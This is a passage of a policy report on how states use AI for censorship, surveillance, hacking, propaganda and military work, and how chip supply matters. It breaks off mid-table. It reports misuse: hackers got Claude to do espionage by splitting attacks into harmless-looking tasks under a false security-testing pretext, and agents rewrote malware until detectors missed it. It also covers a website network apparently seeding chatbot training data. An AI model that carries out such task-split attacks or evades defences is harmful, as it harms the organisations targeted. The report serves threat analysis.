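Chinese rules make AI developers censor their own products. Under a national standard issued in 2025, a developer must test its model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from terrorism to violating "core socialist values". The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on forbidden topics and fewer than 5% of those on permitted ones, so a developer can't comply by making a model that refuses everything.

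Earlier research had shown that Chinese models censor text, and Ryan and colleagues tested whether they also censor descriptions of images. They compared four Chinese models with two American ones, running two of the Chinese models through both a Singapore-based and an American host. They used about 200 images, of which 160 covered 12 sensitive topics, including the Tiananmen Square massacre, Falun Gong and Taiwan, and the rest formed three control groups. They asked each model to describe each image and explain its likely meaning, in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and ran every test three times.

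| Model and host | Sensitive images answered | Content of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL, Alibaba's own service | Under 30% | Too few to analyse |
| Qwen3 VL, American host | 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese, 65% in Traditional | Omissions and official wording, especially in Chinese |
| GLM 4.5V, Z.ai's own service | None on party leaders or Uyghur protests, under 30% on five other topics | Too few to analyse |
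| GLM 4.5V, American host | Nearly all | Omissions; answers varied by language |
| Ernie 4.5 VL | Nearly all | Omissions, official wording and explicit caution |
| DeepSeek VL2 | Nearly all | Omissions, possibly because the model is weak |
| GPT-5 | Nearly all | Some caution, for example in naming people |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nearly all | The fewest restrictions |

The comparison between hosts shows that censorship happens in at least two places. Alibaba's own service refused 15% of the control images, which were mostly of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches. The same Qwen model on an American host described all of them, so a filter around the model must have caused the refusals. But Qwen also refused many sensitive images on the American host when the question was in Chinese, so Alibaba seems to have trained some of the censorship into the model.

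Users may find omissions harder to notice than refusals. The Chinese models tended to describe pictures of Tiananmen without words such as "crackdown", and Ernie and Qwen often called Falun Gong a cult. In the CIVICUS interview, Ryan recalls that an Alibaba model described Uyghur rights protesters as people holding signs with "incorrect statements". The answer could also depend on the language of the question. When asked in English, Ernie declined to describe a set of purged officials, but it gave its least censored answer in Traditional Chinese. This suggests that its developers' controls are patchy.

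This is ASPI's strongest evidence on censorship because the researchers observed the behaviour directly instead of relying on tenders or sales pages. However, they could not use services inside China, which require a Chinese phone number or a company account, and they chose images likely to trigger censorship. Some omissions may come from training on Chinese text that censors had already cleaned, without any further decision by the developer. ChatGPT also declined to identify Hu Jintao, China's former president, probably because of a privacy policy. An omission alone therefore doesn't prove political censorship, but the pattern across topics and languages is much more convincing evidence of it.

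### Censorship on the platforms

China's laws make social media companies responsible for what their users post, which has created a market for censorship software. Tencent sells a service that checks text, images, audio and video, and says a related system gives users risk scores and can monitor group chats at work. Baidu offers moderation software that clients can install on their own servers, and says it has cooperated with police in more than 100 criminal cases. ByteDance says software and human reviewers check videos on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, before the app recommends them widely.

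These descriptions come from the companies, which are selling a product or reassuring a regulator. A 2022 regulation requires recommendation systems to spread "positive energy", which gives companies a legal reason to push some posts down the rankings. Outsiders can see when a post disappears, but they can rarely tell when a platform has quietly demoted one, and they cannot measure how often this happens.

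Ryan and colleagues examined 100 job advertisements that Chinese companies posted in 2025 for content reviewers. The jobs usually paid 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840, and employers asked for qualities such as "political acumen". Reviewers also correct the software's mistakes, which helps to train it.

Companies still need these reviewers because software misses satire, new slang and sudden changes in what the party considers sensitive. A better model might replace many of them, but running more copies of the same model would not. Software is already far cheaper than people for the same amount of reading. Renting one H100 for a month costs about $1,440, roughly the pay of two or three reviewers. On the assumptions used earlier for reading messages, it could process 13 billion tokens in that time, while a person reading 200 words a minute through every working day would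 read about 2 million words.

### The United States

A 2020 presidential order requires federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their unclassified AI uses. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) reports that the combined list for 2024 has more than 2,000 entries, and that independent audits found substantial underreporting and inconsistent categories. In one such audit in 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data from 15 of the 20 agencies that had listed uses. The uses agencies are willing to declare may also differ from what officers do each day.

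Local policing is even harder to track. A researcher studying Chinese police can search millions of contracts in one ministry's database, while a study of how American cities buy AI relied on interviews.

Immigration enforcement offers clearer examples. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) awarded the data company Palantir about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system to help officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. The contract does not show how well the system works. During street stops, ICE officers have also used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a photograph of someone's face with government records. ImmigrationOS, like the platform in Xinjiang, combines records to help officials single people out, though the consequences differ enormously for reasons other than the technology.

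The law explains more of it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's past locations from a phone company. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that Baltimore's police had violated the same amendment by using planes to record people's movements across the city. The First Amendment prevents the government from ordering a platform to delete lawful political speech, which Chinese regulators do routinely.

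These protections have large gaps. Agencies can buy location data from brokers without a warrant, and courts have not settled whether police may run face recognition on anyone in a public place. Limits inside the executive branch are easier to remove. Ryan and colleagues note that the Trump administration dropped civil rights protections from its AI policy and let agencies waive risk controls.

American defendants have faced secret algorithms too. Courts in several states have used COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether someone will reoffend. Journalists found serious racial disparities in its predictions. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin partly because the program's maker kept its method secret. He lost in 2016, but the state's supreme court told judges not to let the score decide a sentence and required written warnings about its limits. In Detroit, police wrongly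 arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software misidentified him. He sued, and a 2024 settlement bars the city's police from arresting anyone based on a face match alone.

Loomis and Williams could take their complaints to judges who didn't answer to the police. In China, the Communist Party controls the police, the prosecutors and the courts. Its Personal Information Protection Law applies to state bodies as well as companies, but it lets state bodies collect data without notifying people if notice would interfere with official duties.

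Ryan and colleagues argue that the main difference between democracies and China is intent, because AI's harms in democracies mostly come from neglect, while China designs its systems to control people. That explanation fits a badly designed welfare algorithm but not immigration enforcement, where American officials deliberately use AI tools to find and remove people. The ability to challenge a system in court is a better distinction, though it does little to help someone deported before a judge hears the case.

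### Chips, political demand or cheaper models

Most of these systems could run on very few chips. On the earlier assumptions, checking one face a second on each of Pudong's 290,000 cameras would take the equivalent of about 19 H100s. A county police bureau could fit the full DeepSeek-R1 model on one server with eight Nvidia H20s, which together count as 1.2 H100 equivalents. If the Shanghai prosecutors' 200,000 documents averaged 5,000 tokens each, training a 30-billion-parameter model on them for one pass would take a single H100 about five days.

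Tenders can show which chips agencies use. In September 2025 the Tibetan branch of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, sought a contractor to move a Tibetan language model to servers with Huawei's Ascend chips. Ryan and colleagues do not say how many chips. The move may reflect a shortage of American chips or Beijing's policy of buying Chinese ones. Either way, the project went ahead on a different supplier's hardware.

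The evidence is strongest for political demand. One study found that Chinese police bought more face recognition after unrest, even when the weather had helped cause the unrest. The study cannot rule out a role for chips, because its controls for each quarter remove any influence of the national chip supply. It explains why one prefecture bought more than another, but not why purchases rose nationwide.

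Better and cheaper models probably explain much of the national rise. Face recognition became reliable in the 2010s, and purchases grew steadily from 2013. DeepSeek released its R1 language model in January 2025, and by February police bureaus were announcing that they had adopted it. China's chip supply could hardly have changed enough in a few weeks to explain this, but a capable model had just become free to download. Some bureaus may have announced adoption mainly to impress their superiors, so the speed of the announcements is better evidence that a capable model was available than of how much police use it.

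The same explanation fits the United States, which has far more chips than China but has not built a national censorship system. ICE bought its new tools under a president who had promised mass deportations.

Chip supply could matter more if police start using language models to watch live video. Using a model to describe one frame per minute from each camera in Pudong, one district of Shanghai, would take about 290 H100s, which a rich district could afford. Describing one frame per second would take more than 17,000.

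## Cyber, influence and military operations

Chinese police can run most of their surveillance tools on a few chips and a free model. Breaking into other governments' networks requires a better model, and since 2025 several state-linked groups have rented one from an American company. States also use AI to write covert propaganda for foreign audiences, and armed forces use it to sort intelligence and find targets.

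### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found hackers using Claude Code, its programming assistant, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

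The hackers built a program that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to many copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The hackers chose the targets, decided when to break in, and approved what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

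Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The company based the figure on the number, speed and pattern of requests, which would not reflect the time people spent building the program. The hackers had to check Claude's results because it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

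Outsiders doubted parts of the account. Anthropic published no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records, and no evidence that the Chinese state was behind the group. The security researcher Dan Tentler told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people to get open models regulated. Anthropic also corrected its first announcement, which gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second. It had meant thousands in total, often several per second.

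These doubts mostly concern who the hackers were and how much the model did on its own. The evidence that they used a commercial model for real break-ins is stronger, because Anthropic could see their requests, and the company has since reported similar cases.

### What the hackers needed

At the corrected rate, the group would have needed roughly 40 H100s, assuming it sent three requests a second, each of 20,000 tokens, to a model with 100 billion active parameters. Anthropic does not disclose the size of its models, so the real number could be several times higher, but it would still be a tiny fraction of the 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside China.

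China had plenty of chips for the job, but the hackers used Claude, an American model running on chips they did not control, even though Anthropic doesn't sell it in China. The most likely reason is that Claude was better at the work than any model they could have run at home, though they may also have wanted to hide among ordinary customers. Either way, China's chip supply did not limit what they could do.

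Renting a model has a serious drawback for spies, because its owner can watch them. Anthropic took ten days to map the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. Anthropic would have seen nothing if the group had run a model on its own servers. A state that hacks therefore has a reason to want a leading model of its own.

### Cases from 2026

The clearest state case since then is Russian. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the group GTG-20006, which the company links to the hackers Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. Western governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. It stole the software development kit for a drone's vision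 system and spent several days working out how the system was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

The group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. Defenders have gained time by learning to recognise an attacker's tools, because the attacker then had to build new ones. This method could remove much of that advantage. The case is better supported than GTG-1002 because Microsoft had, two months earlier, published its own account of one of the group's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi.

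In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware that used Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write its commands. The malware accessed Qwen through Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts models. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to Russian military intelligence. Russia has far fewer AI chips than China or the United States, but the hackers didn't need their own chips or model for this operation.

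Claude also did work that a spy might otherwise have to hire people to do. An operator whom Anthropic describes as aligned with the Chinese government spoke no Arabic but used the model to recruit informants among people close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect, translated the replies and helped build profiles from more than 100 WhatsApp groups. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

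State involvement is less clear in the case of GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company. The group ran 13 AI agents on a schedule to collect public material, including from American military websites, which would suit an intelligence agency. But Anthropic names no state sponsor and says the members focused their hands-on work on victims inside China.

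Hackers without state backing now use much the same methods as state hackers. A single French-speaking activist used stolen access keys to run Claude against 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14. Anthropic concludes that state hackers now differ from others more in their intentions than in their sophistication. If so, a state's resources, including its chips, give it less of an advantage in hacking than they used to.

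Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such attacks are. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a law firm's commentary on earlier Anthropic data, adds that skilled attackers may use open models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The published record therefore probably overrepresents hackers who were willing to be monitored or did not realise they were.

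### Why the best models matter for hacking

The hackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that such models could do more.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete 80% of the time. A task might be finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and its length is the recorded or estimated time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the result was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

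Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, on every attempt. At one doubling every 4.7 months, getting from 16 minutes to eight hours would have taken nearly two years. It took well under a year, though six tasks are too few to show whether progress has permanently sped up.

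AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. A version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A newer version finished it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

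These networks were small and had nobody defending them, and the model started with access to them. A well-run ministry's network would be much harder to attack. But AISI limited each of its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens, so those results understate what the models can do. It also expects that the models would do better in the simulations with more than the 100 million tokens it allowed.

Processing a hundred million tokens takes little computing power. On the assumptions used above, a single H100 could do it in about 19 hours and would cost under $40 to rent for that time, though an AI laboratory would charge a customer far more.

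Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are general-purpose models, not specialised hacking programs. Models get better at hacking as they get better at writing software and staying on task for hours, and AISI notes that the length of ordinary software tasks they can complete has been doubling at a similar rate, every 4.2 months. A government could therefore support frontier AI to help its spies, even if it had no interest in AGI. Hacking is hard to fit into any theory that separates states pursuing general AI from states using control tools, because advances in general AI now improve those tools.

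Chip supply may also matter more if laboratories restrict who can use their best models. A Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all failed. If laboratories can keep state hackers out as well, a government that wants the best hacking model will need either a laboratory willing to provide it or enough chips to train its own. The joint American and British finding that China's Kimi K3 is much weaker at cyber tasks suggests that Beijing does not yet have an equivalent.

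### Covert propaganda

The most ambitious known Chinese system belongs to GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Leaked documents publicised by Vanderbilt University researchers in August 2025 describe software that studies people's online behaviour and writes posts tailored to them for fake accounts. GoLaxy had reportedly worked on campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. The company denied the allegations. The system is one of the hardest to assess because there is no public measurement of how many people it reached.

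OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to these reports, the programme had hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, including forging documents and filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended. The programme ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own machines.

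The user may have exaggerated to impress superiors, but OpenAI found online activity that matched several of the claims. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. A few weeks later the user returned with a report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

Investigators grade the reach of such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (posts that stay within one community on one platform) to Category Six. The table covers operations that OpenAI and Anthropic linked to states or to people probably working for states.

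| Operation | Likely sponsor | Measured reach | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Sanae Takaichi | Chinese law enforcement | At most 108 views for one image and four for a video | OpenAI |
| Posts about American data centres and tariffs | Chinese provincial governments, through a contractor, for the first; unclear for the second | Category One | OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) |
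| Reports in a Muslim Brotherhood and Sudan campaign | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | Category Three | Anthropic |
| Work for three propaganda bodies | Iran | Category Three | Anthropic |
| Radio Lengo Songo, Central African Republic | Russia | Category Four | Anthropic |

The Russian operation reached the most people because it had a radio station. Its organiser used Claude to write scripts and staff contracts and to score employees' articles for political loyalty, but the daily audience came from FM broadcasts and from local news outlets that repeated the material. OpenAI noticed a similar pattern in Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Some posts from a single AI-written batch got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, apparently depending on how popular the posting account was.

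An influence operation can publish a huge amount of text and still attract little attention. Anthropic found a French advertising agency running about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages and attracted little visible interest. If each article was 2,000 tokens long, one H100 running a 30-billion-parameter model could have written them all in about an hour. More computing power would not have brought the sites more readers. Fake accounts are also scarcer than text. Within days, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi, by the user's own count.

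The Breakout Scale measures how far a message spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. The companies cannot track most material once it leaves their services. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in exposing the posts about American data centres, because it needs such centres and one of the groups had spread false claims about ChatGPT. But it said plainly that the campaigns had attracted little attention. It could not determine why operators with access to Chinese models had chosen American ones.

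The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories, produced about 3.6 million articles in 2024, though few people visit the sites. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project suggested that the articles were intended largely for the software that gathers text for AI models, so that chatbots would repeat their claims. If that works, Russia could reach chatbot users while laboratories in other countries pay for most of the computing power.

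Estimates of how well it works differ widely. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots repeated false stories 33% of the time when asked about 15 it had deliberately chosen from those the network had spread. Some of its questions assumed that the stories were true or asked for help in spreading them. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review* tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5% of answers and links to the network in 8%. It found that chatbots mostly cited the network on obscure subjects for which they could find little else. A flood of articles can evidently fill gaps in what chatbots find, but there is little evidence that it has changed their answers on subjects that reliable sources cover well.

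### What the Chinese army asks for

The People's Liberation Army publishes many of its requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of them from 2023 and 2024, covering fields such as command, intelligence and targeting. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the three researchers later described tests of AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence and tracking ships.

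Many of the newer requests name DeepSeek. One from August 2025 was for a system that could translate documents, answer questions, and analyse flight paths and images. Others involved using DeepSeek to help control groups of unmanned vehicles or to work with propaganda systems for "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui province wanted a practice network for hackers that DeepSeek could attack. These examples come from *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which McFaul and Bresnick published in April 2026, two days before a congressional committee was due to discuss chip controls.

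The same requests often involve very few chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory sought 16 H100s to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using DeepSeek and Qwen. Sixteen H100s running a 32-billion-parameter model could process more than 6 billion tokens a day. Another unit wanted access to Nvidia's older V100 or A100 chips and 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, equivalent to about 1,140 processor cores running for a year.

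McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. If there were 500 requests for 16 H100s each, they would total 8,000 chips, less than half a percent of the H100 equivalents in China. The requested hardware is for running and adapting models that civilian laboratories have already trained. None of the examples comes close to the 100,000 chips needed to train a frontier model in a few months.

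*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a 2026 fact sheet by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found even smaller numbers. In contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about $1.7 million. If all the chips were as fast as H100s, they would need about 700 years to train a model the size of Grok 4. C4ADS stresses the buyers' ties to the defence industry, but some of these ties are indirect, and the stated purposes include medical AI and managing communications. The purchases show that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions in small lots, but they are much weaker evidence of what the army does with them.

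### How much the tenders miss

Open tenders probably understate the PLA's computing power. The PLA can buy sensitive equipment through closed channels, and a supplier that delivers a finished system may never list the chips inside it. C4ADS found that buyers often included restricted chips in large orders for many other products. Universities and contractors can also do military research on machines they bought for other purposes or on rented computing time.

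The number of suppliers makes such gaps more likely. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024, won by 1,560 organisations. State-owned companies and established defence institutes filled 11 of the top 15 places, but private firms made up almost three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts. Nobody has added up the computing power that these suppliers use for military work.

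But unfilled requests could inflate the total, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents cannot show how widely the army uses AI or American chips.

Some suppliers may be moving away from those chips. Reuters found that organisations linked to the PLA wanted and used Huawei's chips, but it could not confirm a Jamestown Foundation analyst's claim of a broader shift to Chinese hardware. Such a shift would be fairly easy for jobs that need a few dozen chips, because slower chips can still run a trained model.

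### What the Pentagon has put into use

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to its roughly 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini and later added models from xAI and OpenAI. The Pentagon said 1.1 million people had used it by February 2026. That is a much larger known deployment than any in the Chinese tenders, although the figure includes people who tried the site only once.

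Even a deployment on this scale needs few chips. If all 3 million people used 20,000 tokens a day on a model with 100 billion active parameters, they would use about 460 H100s on average. The Pentagon might need several times as many at the busiest hours, but that would still be a tiny share of OpenAI's fleet.

Armed forces have also used commercial models in combat operations. Palantir's Maven system combines satellite images and other intelligence to help officers find and choose targets. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the Maven contract to almost $1.3 billion. In early 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in strikes on Iran. It is unclear how much difference the model made to either.

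The evidence on the US and Chinese militaries is too different to show which uses AI more, but both rely on models that companies trained for civilian customers. The Pentagon negotiates terms with its suppliers, as its dispute with Anthropic showed, while a PLA unit can download DeepSeek without asking permission.

A country's chip supply therefore affects its armed forces mainly through the quality of the models its laboratories can train. McFaul and Bresnick argue on these grounds that limiting China's access to American chips would also slow the PLA. That is plausible for future Chinese models, but the limits would not remove the models the PLA already has. The PLA can also use foreign models. In a 2024 paper, researchers with PLA ties described a military tool they had built on Llama, a model that Meta had trained in the United States and released for anyone to download.

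## States that buy or rent their AI

Most governments use models that somebody else trained, as did the researchers who built a Chinese military tool on Llama. These governments are useful for testing whether chips shape what a state wants. The United States and China differ in chip supply, but both are huge and each treats the other as its main rival. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is acquiring far more chips than its roughly 11 million people are likely to need, while Iran cannot legally buy the best ones. Neither country is trying to overtake the United States or China.

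### Gulf chips: announced, licensed and delivered

The chip deployments announced in the Gulf are much larger than the exports the US has licensed. Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, according to Zawya's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips*. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced a licence for Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip, which is about 6% of the number it plans to deploy. The Emirati company G42 received a licence for the same amount.

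Microsoft had already built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the Emirates, and in September 2025 it got licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. The conversions below count a GB300 as 2.5 H100s and an A100 as 0.315 of an H100, based on its relative speed on 8-bit arithmetic.

| Chips | Status in late 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| G42, Emirates | Licensed | up to 87,500 |
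| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Licensed | up to 87,500 |
| Microsoft, Emirates | In the country | about 7,000 |
| Microsoft, Emirates | Licensed | about 19,000 |
| Humain's three-year plan | Announced | about 1.5 million |

The first four rows add up to about 200,000 H100e, or 1% of the world total that ChinaTalk used. That is still a lot for two small populations. The chips covered by G42's licence could alone complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under six months.

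Deliveries are harder to count because neither Saudi Arabia's Humain nor the UAE has said how many chips arrived in its first shipment. Humain's chief executive announced its shipment shortly after the licence, and the Emirati ambassador in Washington announced his country's in May 2026, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). Some of the Saudi equipment is running. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Humain's cloud service uses Blackwell chips for government and business customers, and that a separate system with AMD chips is live. In October, Humain agreed to add about 6,000 Nvidia chips from late 2026 and 21,000 from mid-2027, though the second batch depends on final agreements.

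The largest site is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and others that is the first part of a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. By August 2026, the builder had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was installing equipment, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Humain's first 6,000 chips will draw 14 megawatts, so at that rate 200 megawatts would supply about 86,000 chips, or about 215,000 H100e. The builder promised to hand over the 200 megawatts this year, but in late October *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reported that its progress was unclear and the rest of the campus was still only planned.

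The war with Iran may change the plan. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and that, according to six people who spoke to Reuters, officials were rethinking how and where to build the campus. Iran, which has few advanced chips, was thus able to damage the computing power of a neighbour that has many. This was ordinary warfare, not an attempt to stop anyone building superintelligence, but it supports the claim that data centres are easy to sabotage.

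### Whether hosting chips means directing them

Gulf rulers have more control over their AI companies than the US government has over American ones. The Emirati national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, controls G42. Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, and since 1 November 2026 the sovereign wealth fund has owned 51% of it and the state oil company Aramco 49%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

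But much of the computing power is for foreign customers. Of the 84 megawatts in Humain's October agreement with Nvidia, 50 are for an unnamed American client, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Amazon is to install and manage up to 150,000 chips in Riyadh. Microsoft uses its chips in the UAE to sell access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as The New Arab's *Microsoft unveils $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE* reports. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) points out that a programme of Humain's size needs paying tenants to justify the cost. If the Saudi government took over the chips those tenants use, it would lose the income that is supposed to pay for the next data centre.

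Washington has also attached conditions. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) describes a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of safeguards under joint American and Emirati oversight. The US Commerce Department also demanded "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) discusses making them public.

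The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a July 2026 rule, lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced chips without a licence. G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies can too. State-owned corporations cannot, and the exemption applies only if Washington has approved every end user. The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or receive a new approval. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the rule does not define "become U.S. companies".

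The rule gives the Emirati state more direct power over chips than hosting does. Since G42 and the government's agencies are all approved users, G42 can apparently run work for the army or the police on its new chips without asking Washington each time. The exemption sets no condition on surveillance of the population, but it has an expiry date, which gives Washington strong leverage over G42's future supply but little say over how the Emirati government uses the chips it already has.

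Clancy and Naugle compare this kind of dependence to flying from another country's airfield, since the owner can withdraw access. They propose measuring a nation's AI sovereignty as the share of its computing power that it controls itself. G42's chips would count in full if control meant ownership, but for much less if it meant control over renewal, repairs and new models. A government could seize a data centre, but the chips would lose their value quickly as newer ones arrived, and the supplier would probably not sell that government any more. Hosting therefore gives the Gulf states bargaining power and some protection for their data, but not full control over how the chips are used.

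### What the Gulf states do with AI

The United Arab Emirates was interested in building advanced models before it had a large supply of chips, which suggests that the supply did not create the interest. The country appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and in 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B, then one of the best open models. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. That works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 and less than 1% of Grok 4's total.

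Later models have been smaller. K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released in September 2025, has 32 billion parameters. It was built on Alibaba's Qwen, so the Emirates still drew on Chinese work after turning to American chips. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM powers a chatbot aimed at more than 400 million Arabic speakers. Both states want models that serve their own languages and customers, but neither has published a plan to train a frontier model.

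States that buy or rent their AI spend more visibly on applying it. On 2 November 2026 the Emirati state oil company ADNOC agreed to use OpenAI's platform to plan drilling and sales, and UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists more than 200 AI applications that ADNOC is using or developing. OpenAI also signed agreements with the Abu Dhabi government and its investment funds. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the Emirates used AI at the end of 2025, more than twice the rate it had published for the United States in November 2025.

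This is early evidence against the abundance explanation. But most of the chips have yet to arrive, and a rich state can pursue general AI without running its own programme. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that Gulf funds are discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. An investor in OpenAI profits if the company builds general AI, but doesn't get to direct the result.

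The Emirates and Saudi Arabia were spying on their critics long before these chips arrived. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence officers had helped the Emirates hack the phones of activists and journalists. Later that year the New York Times reported that ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, was a government spying tool. Its makers denied this. The Associated Press found corporate records linking the app to G42. In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, concluded that a Saudi operator had put Pegasus, an Israeli company's spyware, on the phone of a dissident close to the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. None of this required a data centre full of advanced chips, though more chips could make such spying more thorough.

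### Democracies that fund public computing

Several middle-sized democracies have decided that private data centres are not enough and are paying for computing power themselves. The table gives capacity as of late 2025 or early 2026.

| Government | Working or available | Planned | Main stated purpose |
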